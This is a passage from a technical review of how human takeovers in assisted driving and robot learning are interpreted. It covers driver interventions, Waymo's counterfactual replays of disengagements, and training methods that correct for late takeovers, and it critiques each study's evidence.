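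*An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* found that drivers who intervened more often were less satisfied with the system (a rank correlation of −0.60 between satisfaction and interventions per minute). The correlation was significant for interventions in situations the system was designed for (−0.53) but not for interventions in other situations (−0.32). The paper suggests that drivers forgive a system for limits they know about. That is plausible, but with 17 people the estimates are too uncertain to show that the two correlations differ.

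### Consistent at one bend but not at the next

A driver who intervenes at one sharp bend may not do so at similar bends. Schwager calculated how often each driver intervened out of preference at roundabouts, curves, turns, speed-limit changes and straight stretches. Only four of the 17 drivers changed the system's speed in the same direction on at least 90 percent of their passes through roundabouts, and none did so for any other type of place.

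The pattern was much clearer at individual places. Schwager examined 1,185 pairs of a driver and a place that the driver had passed at least three times. In 29 percent of the pairs, the driver intervened on at least two thirds of the passes, in 59 percent on no more than a quarter, and only 12 percent fell in between. The 29 percent with frequent interventions accounted for 84 percent of the preference interventions in this sample.

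These cutoffs are lenient, since a driver who decided by coin toss on every pass would count as inconsistent only 37.5 percent of the time after three or four passes. Still, 12 percent is far below that, so the consistency is probably real.

These drivers treated bends of the same general type differently, which makes it harder to fit a boundary, because a boundary assigns the same answer to the same state. They may have been responding to something missing from the recorded state, such as a hedge blocking the view at one bend, or they may have been following habits on a familiar road. A missing variable might well affect safety, in which case the engineer could add it to the state. A habit would help predict what that driver does on that road, but it wouldn't help find the safe set.

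### Sorting interventions automatically

Few drivers would record a voice note after every intervention, so Schwager trained classifiers to infer the reason from the car's signals and map data. The data contained 3,195 labeled uses of the accelerator or brake. The best classifier, which passes the signals through many random filters, learned to distinguish 29 reasons. Schwager then grouped its answers into "relevant" interventions, from which the system should learn, and "irrelevant" ones. These groups roughly match the division into voluntary and mandatory interventions, although the relevant group also includes corrections of one kind of map error.

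The classifier reached an F1 score of 92.1 percent on the two groups. F1 combines the share of a group's cases that the classifier finds with the share of cases it assigns to that group that belong there. A simple rule that labels every use of the accelerator relevant and every use of the brake irrelevant already scores 75.1 percent.

The classifier did much worse on braking, which matters most for safety. It recognized at least 93 percent of cases in every relevant class that involved the accelerator, but only about 61 percent of the 161 cases in which drivers slowed down out of preference. Slowing down because a turn feels too fast looks much like slowing down to let someone pass, and the data included no signals about crossing traffic. Because preference braking was rare, misclassified cases would make up only about one in ten events in a set labeled as mandatory braking. The errors would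 matter more to an engineer who wanted to use preference braking as evidence of what feels too fast, since about two fifths of those cases would be missing.

The score may also overstate how well the classifier would work on new drivers. Schwager balanced the test splits by type of intervention. Unless each driver's data also stayed within one split, the classifier could have trained on one pass through a bend and been tested on the same driver's next pass.

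### A system that learns speeds from interventions

In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) used drivers' interventions to adjust the speed-control system at particular places. They assumed that drivers respond late and then overreact, so their algorithm corrects each pedal input for both the delay and the overreaction before learning from it.

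To correct for delay, the algorithm stretches the intervention backwards along the road. If the driver intervenes until position d_end, it moves the speed recorded at position d to

d′ = d − 0.5(d_end − d).

The algorithm keeps the end of the intervention in place and moves its start back by half the intervention's length, up to the distance the car covers in 3 s. It then shifts the recorded speeds, most strongly at the start, so that the stretched section joins the car's actual speed. To correct for overreaction, it averages the result with the system's own planned speeds. It smooths the new profile and uses it as the plan for the next drive. It copies changes to the set speed without averaging.

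Suppose the system plans to drive at 20 m/s, and the driver holds the accelerator from 200 m to 280 m along the road, reaching 26 m/s. The algorithm moves the start of the intervention back to 160 m. The new planned speed, before smoothing, is 23 m/s at the point where the driver reached 26 m/s.

Both corrections are rules of thumb. The backward shift depends on how long the driver held the pedal, not on how late they pressed it, so a driver who accelerates for 4 s gets about twice the correction of one who accelerates for 2 s with the same reaction time. Schwager and colleagues chose the factor of 0.5 by inspecting data from earlier studies. The averaging gives the right speed for a driver who wanted 23 m/s and overshot by 3 m/s. A driver who wanted 26 m/s would have to keep intervening, bringing the plan to 24.5 m/s after the second drive and 25.25 m/s after the third. If that driver doesn't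 mind being 2 m/s too slow, they will stop intervening at 24.5 m/s, and the plan will never reach the 26 m/s they wanted.

The researchers tested the system in a moving simulator on 43 people who regularly used driver assistance. Every drive covered the same 4.5 km of winding country road. After two practice drives, each person drove twice with the ordinary system, intervening as they liked, and once without intervening. They then did the same with the adaptive version. It had already learned from their second drive with the ordinary system, and it updated its plan after every drive with interventions.

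| | Ordinary system | Adaptive system |
|---|---|---|
| General satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with speeds (1 to 5) | 3.06 | 4.14 |
| Share of time with any intervention active | 54.7% | 23.0% |
| Share of time with a pedal intervention | 22.3% | 12.0% |
| Share of time with a changed set speed | 39.8% | 12.4% |

All five differences were statistically significant. Forty of the 43 people preferred the adaptive system's speeds, while 34 rated it higher overall and six rated it lower. Several drivers said they liked its speeds but were confused when the car drove faster or slower than the displayed set speed. The system also learned from accidental interventions, which drivers found irritating to undo.

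The last three rows measure time spent in intervention, although the study describes them as a fall in the frequency of interventions. A changed set speed counts for as long as it remains active, so one movement of the lever can count as a minute of intervention. Once the adaptive system has copied the change, the same speed no longer counts. The drop of nearly half in pedal interventions is easier to interpret.

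The order of the tests is a bigger problem. Everyone used the ordinary system first, so some of the improvement could come from getting used to the road and the simulator. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge this and say that reversing the order would have made the one-hour session much longer. They had also told participants that the systems adapt to drivers in some way, which may have made the ordinary system seem worse when it ignored their corrections. These effects probably don't explain all of the large difference in speed ratings, but a group that drove the ordinary system throughout would have shown how much they explain.

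The study also doesn't show that correcting for delay helped, because it compared the whole algorithm only with no learning. A simpler version that replayed the driver's speeds might have done just as well, or might have been unpleasantly jerky. The backward shift resembles the pre-takeover windows that some robot-learning methods use, but this experiment doesn't test those windows separately either.

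### A preferred speed is not a safety limit

The algorithm looks for the speed the driver prefers. Someone who likes to take a bend at 21 m/s may press the accelerator at 18 m/s and the brake at 24 m/s. Both interventions help to locate the preferred speed, but the driver accelerates because the car is further inside the safe set than they want. Braking is more informative about safety, since it at least puts an upper limit on the speed the driver finds comfortable. On the commutes, only about 12 percent of preference interventions used the brake or lowered the set speed.

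The simulator study also left out the situations in which a safety boundary would matter. Schwager and colleagues designed the route so that the system could handle everything on it, and they treated every intervention as voluntary. Drivers were choosing among mostly safe speeds. Higher satisfaction is the right measure of success for that problem, but it wouldn't show whether the learned speeds left enough room to stop for a truck around the next bend.

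The calculation also leaves out grip. On a bend with a radius of 100 m, a car can hold about 28 m/s on a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.8, but only 19.8 m/s if rain halves the friction. If the system plans 18 m/s and the driver shows it 21 m/s on two dry days, the plan rises to 19.5 m/s after the first drive and 20.25 m/s after the second. If rain halves the friction on the third day and nothing else limits the speed, the car will enter the bend too fast to stay on the road, even though each update brought the plan closer to the speed the driver wanted. Schwager and colleagues did reduce the backward stretching around sharp bends for safety, but they based the reduction on the shape of the road, which they already knew from the map.

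## Replays of what would have happened without the takeover

A driver who takes over never learns whether the car would have avoided a crash on its own, as Tesla users pointed out in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023). In a replay, an engineer tries to recover that outcome by reconstructing the scene in a simulator, letting the automated system continue from the moment of the takeover, and checking whether the car hits anything. The result can provide the reference point that takeover states lack for locating the boundary of the safe set. Google was already replaying its test drivers' takeovers by the start of 2016, according to Fortune (2016).

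### From takeover to simulated contact

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) describes how Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, simulates what would have happened without a takeover. The simulator starts with the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover and feeds the recorded sensor data to the driving software. The software then drives the simulated car for a few seconds. If the simulated car's path never overlaps with the recorded path of anyone else, the replay ends without a contact.

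The other people in a replay move as they did in response to the human driver, so an overlap doesn't necessarily mean there would have been a collision. Schwall and colleagues give the example of software that slows down for a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again. The driver behind has no reason to slow down, so in the replay the recorded car hits the slowing Waymo. Waymo then replaces the recorded path with a model of how a person would respond, including a reaction time and limits on braking and swerving. The replay counts as a contact only if the vehicles still touch.

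### What Waymo counted

The data cover just over 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, Arizona, nearly all of them driven in 2019 with a trained operator at the wheel. Schwall and colleagues report 47 contacts, 18 actual and 29 simulated. In 27 of the 29, the operator had avoided a real contact. In the other two, a contact happened despite the takeover, but the replay predicted a harder impact without it, so the researchers counted the simulated version. Five of the simulated contacts would probably have set off an airbag, and none would have been likely to cause life-threatening injuries.

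The exact share of disengagements that led to contact in simulation is unknown, because Schwall and colleagues don't give the total number of disengagements. They do say that more than 99.9 percent led to no simulated contact, so the 29 contacts imply more than 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles. But this total includes every time the automation stopped driving, for any reason, and only a tiny fraction were related to safety. An engineer fitting a boundary would need the share among safety-related takeovers, which could be much higher.

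### Records with a reason but no replay

Other records give the reason for an intervention but don't show what would have happened without it. In *Learning from Disengagements*, Hans and Adamy (2025) reviewed video of 183 interventions by safety drivers sitting in cars that 25 trainees drove remotely in Las Vegas. They sorted the interventions by reason, such as the trainee braking too late for a sign or drifting out of the lane. They kept only cases in which the safety driver had been right to step in, so the data can't show how many interventions were unnecessary. Adding replays would be difficult because a trainee can't be rerun the way software can.

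California had a similar problem with its disengagement reports. According to Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, the robotaxi developer Nuro recorded 103 disengagements in 210,544 miles in 2024 and 244 in 157,561 miles in 2025. Its rate tripled, from one every 2,044 miles to one every 646. Replays could have helped show whether the software had become worse or the test drivers more cautious.

The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that, under the rules that replaced those reports, companies must report a takeover only if the test driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that kept the system from driving reliably. Companies report hard braking separately, and the DMV proposed to define it as slowing by at least 3 m/s, at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on roads with limits of 35 mph or higher. If the software misses a stopped truck and the test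 driver starts braking 60 m away at 20 m/s, the driver can stop in time by braking at only 3.3 m/s². That takeover may have prevented a crash, yet it might not have to be reported in either category. Mandatory replays would identify it, but each company would be evaluating its own system with its own simulator.

### How other people would have reacted

Replaying other road users exactly as recorded produces many false collisions. *AETHER* (2026) compared four driving systems in scenes reconstructed from real drives, and 39 to 47 percent of the runs ended in a collision. Most of these were not the system's fault. Typically, a recorded car drove into the back of a test car that was no longer where it had been in the recording. Once the other cars could react, such collisions fell from 195 to 9 in 656 matched runs, while collisions that were the system's fault did not change significantly.

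A replay that lets other drivers react has to assume how they behave. In *Apollo World* (2026), the test car collided in 2.1 percent of a set of busy traffic scenes when the other drivers were at their most cautious, 3.8 percent at the default setting, and 15.6 percent when they were at their most aggressive. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) found that traffic models that matched recorded traffic more closely did not always react better when the automated car departed from the recording.

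Waymo's models give a single response to each situation. Schwall and colleagues chose this for simplicity and acknowledge that it can cause errors in both directions. A real driver might have avoided a simulated collision, or might have been distracted in a replay classified as harmless. When nearly every replay is harmless, the second error could matter more. If each of 29,000 harmless replays had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision, the takeovers would have prevented about 29 more contacts than Waymo counted, roughly doubling the total.

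### Errors close to contact

Small simulation errors matter most in the last few meters before the edge. *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026), a method for training driving software, uses a simple motion model to forecast collisions. In the last two seconds before collisions in CARLA, a more detailed driving simulator, the forecast time of impact was off by 0.18 s on average. At 20 m/s that is 3.6 m, enough to put a car 27 m from the truck on the wrong side of the true edge at 25 m. The average leaves out moments when the model missed the coming collision entirely.

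Simulators that generate video of the future can make much larger errors. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested two of them on 100 real crashes, starting half a second before impact. One generated a collision in only 9 cases and the other in only 12. In the rest, the car left its given path, the gap stopped closing, or the other vehicle changed course or vanished. The paper attributes this to training data in which dangerous moments nearly always end well, partly because drivers and safety operators step in. A simulator trained on successful takeovers may therefore fail to generate the crash that a takeover prevented, making the takeover look unnecessary.

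Adding crash videos to the training data raised the number of correctly generated collisions to 86. The new model also generated collisions in 8 percent of harmless clips from the crash dataset, and in no more than 1 percent of ordinary driving clips. Even a 1 percent rate would produce mostly false alarms when real danger is rare. If one takeover in 1,000 prevented a crash, the model would produce about 12 false alarms for every correct one.

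Shorter replays are easier to trust, but they may end before anything happens. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) considers only the first second or so after the car's action changes, before other people have had much time to respond. A car 60 m from the truck and travelling at 20 m/s would still be 40 m away when such a replay ended.

### A failing policy and a hopeless state

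Even a perfect replay shows only what one policy, the rule or software that chooses the car's actions, would have done. Suppose a driver takes over 40 m from the truck at 20 m/s. At that speed the car needs 25 m to stop under full braking, so the true edge of the safe set is 25 m from the truck, whichever software the car runs. If the software would have braked fully at 30 m, the car would have stopped with 5 m to spare, and the takeover was unneeded. If an update makes the software wait until 22 m, the car would hit the truck at about 7 m/s without the takeover, so the same takeover becomes necessary.

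Schwall and colleagues replayed each takeover with the software version the car was running at the time. They reasoned that a newer version would have an unfair advantage because Waymo had used those same takeovers to improve it. Their counts therefore describe the 2019 software.

According to the replays, Waymo's software would have had 27 contacts that its operators avoided by taking over. Because the operators succeeded, the states in which they took over were inside the safe set, so a needed takeover doesn't mark the set's true edge. The operators' success is better evidence of where that edge lies than the simulated failures, and it doesn't require a simulator.

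Showing that a state lies beyond the true edge of the safe set is much harder, because it means showing that every available control fails. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) reruns failed simulations with a modified policy, starting one minimum reaction time before the failure. If the modified policy prevents the failure, the failure was avoidable. If it doesn't, a different policy, or the same one started earlier, may still have prevented it.

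Results from Zhong and colleagues show that whether a collision seems avoidable depends on which maneuvers the search includes. They took 7,226 moments from the last second before collisions and looked for a plan that would avoid the collision in their motion model. A standard automated expert, which mainly brakes along its planned route, found one in 55 percent of cases. An expert that could also shift sideways found one in 69 percent. About a third of the states in which the standard expert found no plan were therefore recoverable, at least in the model.

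The remaining states didn't necessarily lead to a collision either. In separate runs, the second expert braked whenever it found no plan and a collision was imminent, and only about 21 percent of those cases ended in a collision of any kind. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to cautious collision checks, which treat vehicles as larger than they are. A failed search is therefore poor evidence that a state lies outside the safe set, though finding a plan does show that the state lies inside it if the simulation is accurate.

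A standard based on human ability falls between these two. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) simulates a scenario repeatedly to estimate the probability that a skilled, attentive driver fails to prevent a collision. At 20 m/s, a driver who needs 0.75 s to react can avoid hitting the truck only from at least 40 m away. Software that brakes immediately, but at only 4 m/s², needs 50 m. At 30 m, neither can avoid a collision, although the car is still 5 m inside the true edge of the safe set.

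### How late an automated expert can take over

Zhong and colleagues also measured what happens when a takeover comes later than planned. In CARLA, an automated expert supervised a driving policy. The expert knew the exact positions and speeds of the road users in the policy's field of view. It took over when the motion model predicted that emergency braking on the current path would no longer prevent a collision but another combination of steering and speed would. The predicted collision was usually less than a second away.

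The researchers then shifted these takeovers by 0.15 or 0.3 s in either direction. They counted collisions with the road user that had triggered the takeover, both during any delay and in the two seconds afterwards. With the normal timing, 11.1 percent of cases ended in such a collision. A delay of 0.3 s, during which a car at 10 m/s travels only 3 m, raised this to 28.0 percent. Taking over earlier did not clearly reduce collisions.

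The finding about earlier takeovers is weaker than the one about delays, because the experiment didn't test takeovers at a point when braking alone would have been enough. The researchers delayed takeovers by making the expert wait. To bring them forward, they let the expert respond to collisions that were further off, but still only after the model predicted that braking would be insufficient. Some of the remaining collisions may also have come from things the model leaves out, such as certain fixed obstacles, and starting earlier wouldn't necessarily have prevented those.

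Because this was a simulation, Zhong and colleagues could also let the policy continue after the trigger fired and check whether the trigger was right. It fired within two seconds before a collision in 180 episodes and too early in another 40, which gives the 82 percent precision they report. But it also fired in 204 episodes that had no collision, and if those are included, only 42 percent of its first alarms came within two seconds before a collision.

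The steep rise in collisions shows that this expert normally takes over close to its last useful moment. A person's last useful moment comes earlier, because the expert acts almost as soon as the trigger fires, whereas drivers in real cars took 1.14 s on average to react in the manufacturers' data that Liang and colleagues collected. A driver alerted less than a second before impact would typically still be reaching for the brake when the car hit. To be braking by the expert's deadline, an average driver would have to start reacting 1.14 s before it, which is 23 m farther back at 20 m/s. The driver may also choose a worse maneuver than the expert and need still more room. A better controller than the expert might prevent some of the collisions that followed the delay, so the expert's deadline can come before the car reaches the true edge of the safe set.

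## Learning experiments that correct for late takeovers

A robot that learns from takeovers has to work out which of its actions the person objected to. The log records when the person took control, but the mistake usually came earlier. How much earlier depends on the person's reaction time and on how long they waited to see whether the robot would recover. Some training methods assume that the robot's actions were bad for the same length of time before every takeover. Others move the takeover label back by a set number of seconds, or use the person's estimate, given afterwards, of how late the takeover was.

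### A fixed window before each takeover

The usual baseline, HG-DAgger, trains the robot to copy what the person does after taking over and ignores what the robot did before. A car trained this way on late takeovers could learn to brake hard 30 m from a truck without learning to slow down at 60 m. In *Learning from Interventions* (2020), Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues proposed also using the timing of takeovers, and they developed the method further in *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021). An appendix to the later paper describes a robot that copies every recovery perfectly and still needs rescuing on every run, because nothing in its training discourages it from getting into trouble.

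Their method learns a cost Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and the robot always picks the cheapest action. Three constraints shape the cost:

- Q(s, a) ≤ B wherever the person left the robot alone, except just before a takeover.
- Q(s, a) > B in a fixed window just before a takeover.
- Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for each action a that the person took while in control and every alternative a′.

B is the line between good enough and bad. Training penalizes each violation in proportion to its size.

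Spencer and colleagues tested the method on a one-tenth-scale car that planned its route from 64 short maneuvers, each lasting 15 control steps and covering about 3 m. They labeled the last 15 steps before a takeover as bad because the planner looked that far ahead, not to match human reaction time, which they noted was usually much shorter. Training runs lasted 50 to 70 steps, so the window could take up more than a fifth of a run. They say that a poorly chosen window only makes the method behave more like HG-DAgger, but they report no test of different window lengths.

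On a sharp right turn with a human supervisor, the car learned to avoid collisions after 311 samples of human driving and 1,120 samples in total. HG-DAgger needed only 223 and 560. The extra labels made the driving smoother. The finished policy scored 0.0135 on a measure of jerky steering, compared with 0.0217 for HG-DAgger and 0.0114 for the human. It kept an average distance of 0.40 m from obstacles, compared with 0.44 m for HG-DAgger and 0.68 m for the human, so labeling the run-up to takeovers as bad evidently didn't make the car adopt the human's margin.

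In simulation, Spencer and colleagues used a program as the supervisor and varied how much error it tolerated before stepping in. An intermediate threshold worked best. Stepping in at the slightest error took more expert time and kept the robot from making mistakes it could learn from, while hardly ever stepping in taught it little. In another simulated task, the supervisor gave very different scores to states that looked alike. Both methods learned quickly at first and then stopped improving, because the labels marked some bad states as good and some good states as bad. Spencer and colleagues compare this supervisor to a human novice. Changing the length of the window wouldn't help here, since the errors have no consistent direction.

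### Sub-goals and a penalty at the takeover

Bi, Dhiman and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions Using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning*, account for reaction time in their method. They interpolate the person's actions back in time from the takeover, much as the speed-control system tested on drivers extended pedal inputs backwards along the road. They also split the policy into two levels. The upper level predicts a sub-goal, a state the robot should reach some time later, and the lower level chooses actions to get there. If a driver reacts half a second late but returns to the middle of the lane, the sub-goal is still right even though the steering began too late.

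The method learned faster and performed better in the end than ordinary learning from demonstrations. But the two approaches differed in data source, timing correction and policy structure, so the comparison can't show how much the timing correction contributed. Sub-goals also specify where the robot should go, while a safety boundary has to specify which states to avoid.

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, instead train the robot by reinforcement learning, with a reward of −1 for the step just before a takeover and 0 for every other step. The value function spreads the penalty to earlier states, so no one has to choose a window of steps before the takeover to penalize. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a state 15 steps before an unavoidable takeover has a value of −0.86. If the robot could still have avoided the takeover from that state, the state's value rises toward zero as the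 robot learns how.

In effect, the method treats the takeover states as the failure set. If drivers have already allowed for braking when they take over, the learned value includes the stopping distance twice, as in the earlier example of the filter that braked at 65 m.

The method also relies on the person taking over at informative moments. In most of the simulated tests, the supervisor stepped in with probability 0.95 when its own action was clearly better than the robot's, and with probability 0.05 otherwise. The table compares this with takeovers at random moments. Scores are averaged over supervisors of different skill, and a score of 100 matches a reference expert.

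| Task | Takeovers after poor actions | Takeovers at random | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | 78 | 35 | 54 |
| Two-legged walking | 104 | 67 | 37 |
| One-legged hopping | 109 | 91 | 49 |

Informative timing helped in every task, but on the hopping task random takeovers were nearly as good and beat every imitation method that Luo and colleagues tried. A good final policy is therefore weak evidence that the takeovers marked the right states. When a human supervised a physical robot arm, the method reached 100 percent success at fitting a peg into a tight hole after six rounds of practice, and 95 percent at unfolding a cloth after seven. Those trials did not measure how late the human took over.

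*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) directly tested the penalty with delayed takeovers. A simulated supervisor stopped the robot a fixed number of steps after it met the criterion for a takeover. The paper compared RLIF with its own method, RIFT, which adds a second penalty for departing from a policy the robot learned earlier by imitation.

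| Delay (steps) | Success rate, RLIF | Success rate, RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| 32 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

RLIF's results up to 20 steps are too noisy to rank, with confidence intervals of around ±0.2, but its performance clearly collapses at 32 steps. The penalty then falls on actions unrelated to the mistake, and reinforcement learning has trouble identifying which earlier action was responsible.

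RIFT had the same misplaced penalties, but its performance hardly dropped, probably because the imitated policy already contains most of what the robot needs to know about the task. This limits how much a misplaced penalty can change the policy. When Pronovost and colleagues started from a policy that had learned only from takeovers, RIFT barely improved that policy's success rate of nearly 50 percent. RIFT is therefore a good way to train a robot from late takeovers, but it doesn't locate the mistakes any better.

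The same experiments compared missed takeovers with unneeded ones. If the supervisor has a 0.8 probability of overlooking a persistent problem at each step, the takeover comes four steps late on average. At 0.99, it comes 99 steps late. RIFT still succeeded in 95 percent of runs at 0.99, while RLIF fell to 20 percent. RIFT's success rate fell further, to 61 percent, when 99 percent of otherwise successful runs contained an unneeded takeover. An unneeded takeover ends the run, so the robot never reaches the states that would have followed. A very cautious supervisor would create the same gap in a log, because the car would rarely get near the true edge of the safe set.

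### Moving the label 1.5 seconds earlier

*ValueFormer* (Sa, Stulov and Bhageria, 2026) corrects for late takeovers with a fixed time shift. A two-armed robot makes sandwiches from six ingredients while an operator watches and takes over when something goes wrong. The researchers trained a separate network to estimate, from the last 8 seconds of camera images and joint positions, the probability that the robot is making a mistake.

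The station records when the operator is in control, but the operator reacts some time after the error. Sa and colleagues therefore mark the robot's behavior as a mistake from 1.5 s before each takeover until 3 s after it. They don't train this output on the period from 5 s to 1.5 s before the takeover, because the robot might have been doing either well or badly then. They also limit labels derived from takeovers to 20 percent of the training frames. The rest come from hand-labeled recordings or expert demonstrations.

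Sa and colleagues do not explain how they derived the 1.5 s shift or report measuring their operators' latency. Their network reads two frames per second, so the shift amounts to three frames. Some of their 48 training runs used a shift of 2 s and left out everything back to 6 s, but these runs also changed the shape of another training target, so they don't isolate the effect of the shift. All 48 runs beat all six runs that used only hand-made labels, which shows the benefit of adding takeover data rather than of shifting the labels. They report no run with the labels left at the recorded takeover, which would have tested the shift.

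The monitor's average precision, a measure of how well it separates mistakes from normal behavior, rose from 0.38 to 0.82 on 24 recordings kept out of training. The correct answers for this test also came from takeovers, so a model trained on takeovers had an advantage. Sa and colleagues acknowledge that the score measures agreement with the operator's interventions, not with an independent definition of failure.

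They treat the warning time as an exception because they measure it from the recorded takeover, not the shifted label. The monitor gave a sustained alert before 95 percent of takeovers, up from 35 percent, with a median lead of 2.4 s. This helps an operator who watches several robots. It is weaker evidence of when the mistakes began, because training penalized the network for giving no alert 1.5 s before a takeover but not for giving one up to 5 s before. The median alert falls between those two times, in a period that the training left out.

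Sa and colleagues also say that the predictions lag the true failure by several seconds, roughly half of the network's 8-second history. If these alerts lag the failure by 4 s and come 2.4 s before the takeover, the failure would begin 6.4 s before the takeover. The training labels would have marked the first 1.4 s of the failure as good behavior, and a shift of 1.5 s would be much too short.

When the monitor selected which parts of the robot's own behavior to learn from, the robot completed 17 of 20 sandwiches instead of 14. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.45), as the paper acknowledges, and this test didn't isolate the effect of the shift either.

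### What a shift does to a boundary

The late driver from the earlier example, who trusts only 4 m/s² of the car's 8 m/s² of braking and reacts 1 s late, shows which errors a backward shift can correct. The table moves each recorded takeover back along the road by the distance the car covers in 1 s or 1.5 s, assuming constant speed.

| Speed (m/s) | True edge (m) | Recorded takeover (m) | Moved back 1 s (m) | Moved back 1.5 s (m) |
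|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 12 |
| 10 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 25 | 30 | 50 | 60 |
| 30 | 56.25 | 82.5 | 112.5 | 127.5 |

A 1 s shift matches the driver's latency, so it recovers the driver's own boundary at every speed. At 10 m/s this makes a dangerous label safe, because the recorded takeover was 3.75 m too close to the truck and the shifted one is 6.25 m farther out than necessary. At 20 m/s the recorded takeover was already 5 m outside the true edge, and the shift increases that error to 25 m because latency had been offsetting part of the driver's caution. A 1.5 s shift moves the label another 10 m out at 20 m/s.

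The shift does not help with precautionary takeovers. If a driver takes the wheel 200 m before roadworks at 20 m/s, without any lapse or hesitation, the shift still places the label at 230 m.

Shifting labels back can still be justified when the result will feed a safety filter, because braking too late is worse than braking too early. An engineer who doesn't know a driver's latency may reasonably choose a generous shift, but that shift is a safety margin and should not be reported as an estimate of where the driver or the car reaches a limit.

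Leaving out the ambiguous period reduces labeling mistakes, but the remaining labels no longer determine the boundary. With ValueFormer's settings, the late driver's takeover at 20 m/s would label the road from 60 m inward as bad and the road beyond 130 m as good, leaving the 70 m between them unlabeled. A classifier could fit these labels perfectly with its boundary anywhere in that gap, so the boundary's position depends on the classifier's design and on other takeovers. In this case, the driver's boundary at 50 m is outside the gap.

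### Asking people how late they were

A fixed window or shift gives the same correction to a driver who reacted at once and one who was looking at a phone. Zhu and colleagues use the expert's report of lateness to treat such takeovers differently. Their method, Learning from Delayed Interventions, assumes that every action has some cost in the expert's eyes and that the expert takes over when the total over the last w steps exceeds a threshold:

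c(s_{t−w}, a_{t−w}) + … + c(s_t, a_t) > α.

An attentive expert has a low α, and a distracted or trusting one has a high α. If a car drifts out of its lane at a cost of 0.1 per step, it crosses a threshold of 1 after about 10 steps and a threshold of 2 after about 20. If it drifts five times as fast, the two crossings are about two steps apart. One large error can exceed even a high threshold immediately. The delay for a given α therefore depends on how fast the cost accumulates. This is more realistic than a constant shift for an expert who is waiting to see whether the robot recovers. It is less realistic for an expert who is slow to press the brake, since that delay is about the same however fast the danger is growing.

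After each takeover, the expert rates it on four levels:

1. The robot made a minor mistake, such as slowing down slightly.
2. The robot made a significant mistake that would lead to a crash within 10 steps, or it slowed down substantially or missed a clear opportunity.
3. The run would have ended without immediate action.
4. The robot had already crashed, or the expert took over but could not save the run.

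Zhu and colleagues use the rating as α and never convert it into a time. They compare stretches of driving in pairs instead. Suppose stretch A ended in a takeover at threshold α_A, and the expert left stretch B alone at threshold α_B. Then the total cost of A was more than α_A, and the total cost of B was at most α_B. If α_A is at least as high as α_B,

cost(A) > α_A ≥ α_B ≥ cost(B),

so A must have cost more than B. If α_A is lower, the order is unknown. An alert expert who takes over at level 1 shows only that the cost was above 1, and a distracted expert who leaves the car alone at level 3 shows only that it was at most 3.

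A neural network then learns a cost for each state and action so that the totals agree with these comparisons. If its totals for the two stretches are C_A and C_B, it assigns the probability

e^{C_A}/(e^{C_A} + e^{C_B})

to A being the costlier one, and training pushes this probability up. Nobody has to say which step in A was the mistake. Actions that also appear in many untouched stretches end up cheap, so the blame tends to settle on actions that occur mainly before takeovers.

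The comparisons depend on accurate thresholds for the stretches without takeovers. The expert rates only takeovers, so a stretch that a distracted driver ignored has no rating. If its logged α is low, the method may wrongly infer that the stretch has a low cost.

Zhu and colleagues had human experts supervise a simulated car on a four-lane highway, and the experts took over more than 2,200 times in all. A run ended early if the car hit another vehicle, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

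| Training method | Share of runs that ended early | Distance traveled | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window (Expert Intervention Learning) | 1.00 | 130 | 2.77 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.85 | 510 | 2.34 |
| Learning from Delayed Interventions | 0.34 | 928 | 2.23 |
| The same, with imprecise ratings | 0.58 | 706 | 2.20 |
| The same, without extra unsupervised runs | 0.50 | 833 | 2.29 |
| The same, without the noisy-action loss | 0.99 | 381 | 3.01 |

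Distance and speed are in the simulator's own units. To produce imprecise ratings, the researchers replaced the expert's rating of each takeover with the level of lateness they had asked the expert to aim for. This raised the share of failed runs from 0.34 to 0.58, so the expert's ratings evidently contained useful information.

The fixed-window method did worse than HG-DAgger, which doesn't use timing. Zhu and colleagues got poor results when they labeled everything outside a 5-step window as good, and also when they labeled everything inside a 30-step window as bad. For the comparison, they labeled states as good only outside the 30-step window, which resembles ValueFormer's discarded period. The car still failed in every run. They blame late takeovers for making the learned cost too optimistic.

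That explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate it. The new method also trained on unsupervised runs in which every crash counted as level 4. A second loss was used to train the network on expert actions with random noise added, so that it would rate larger deviations as worse. Without this loss, the new method failed in 99 percent of runs, about as often as the fixed-window method. Zhu and colleagues describe using the loss in their own method and in two of the baselines, but not in the fixed-window one. Adding it to that baseline would have shown how much of the gap comes from the treatment of delay.

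The differences were smaller in two other driving tasks. On a roundabout, 24 percent of runs ended early with the new method, 30 percent with the fixed window and 36 percent with HG-DAgger. At an intersection, the figures were 40, 44 and 45 percent, in the same order. The new method had fewer takeovers to learn from in these tasks, and other simulated cars often blocked the intersection after crashing into one another.

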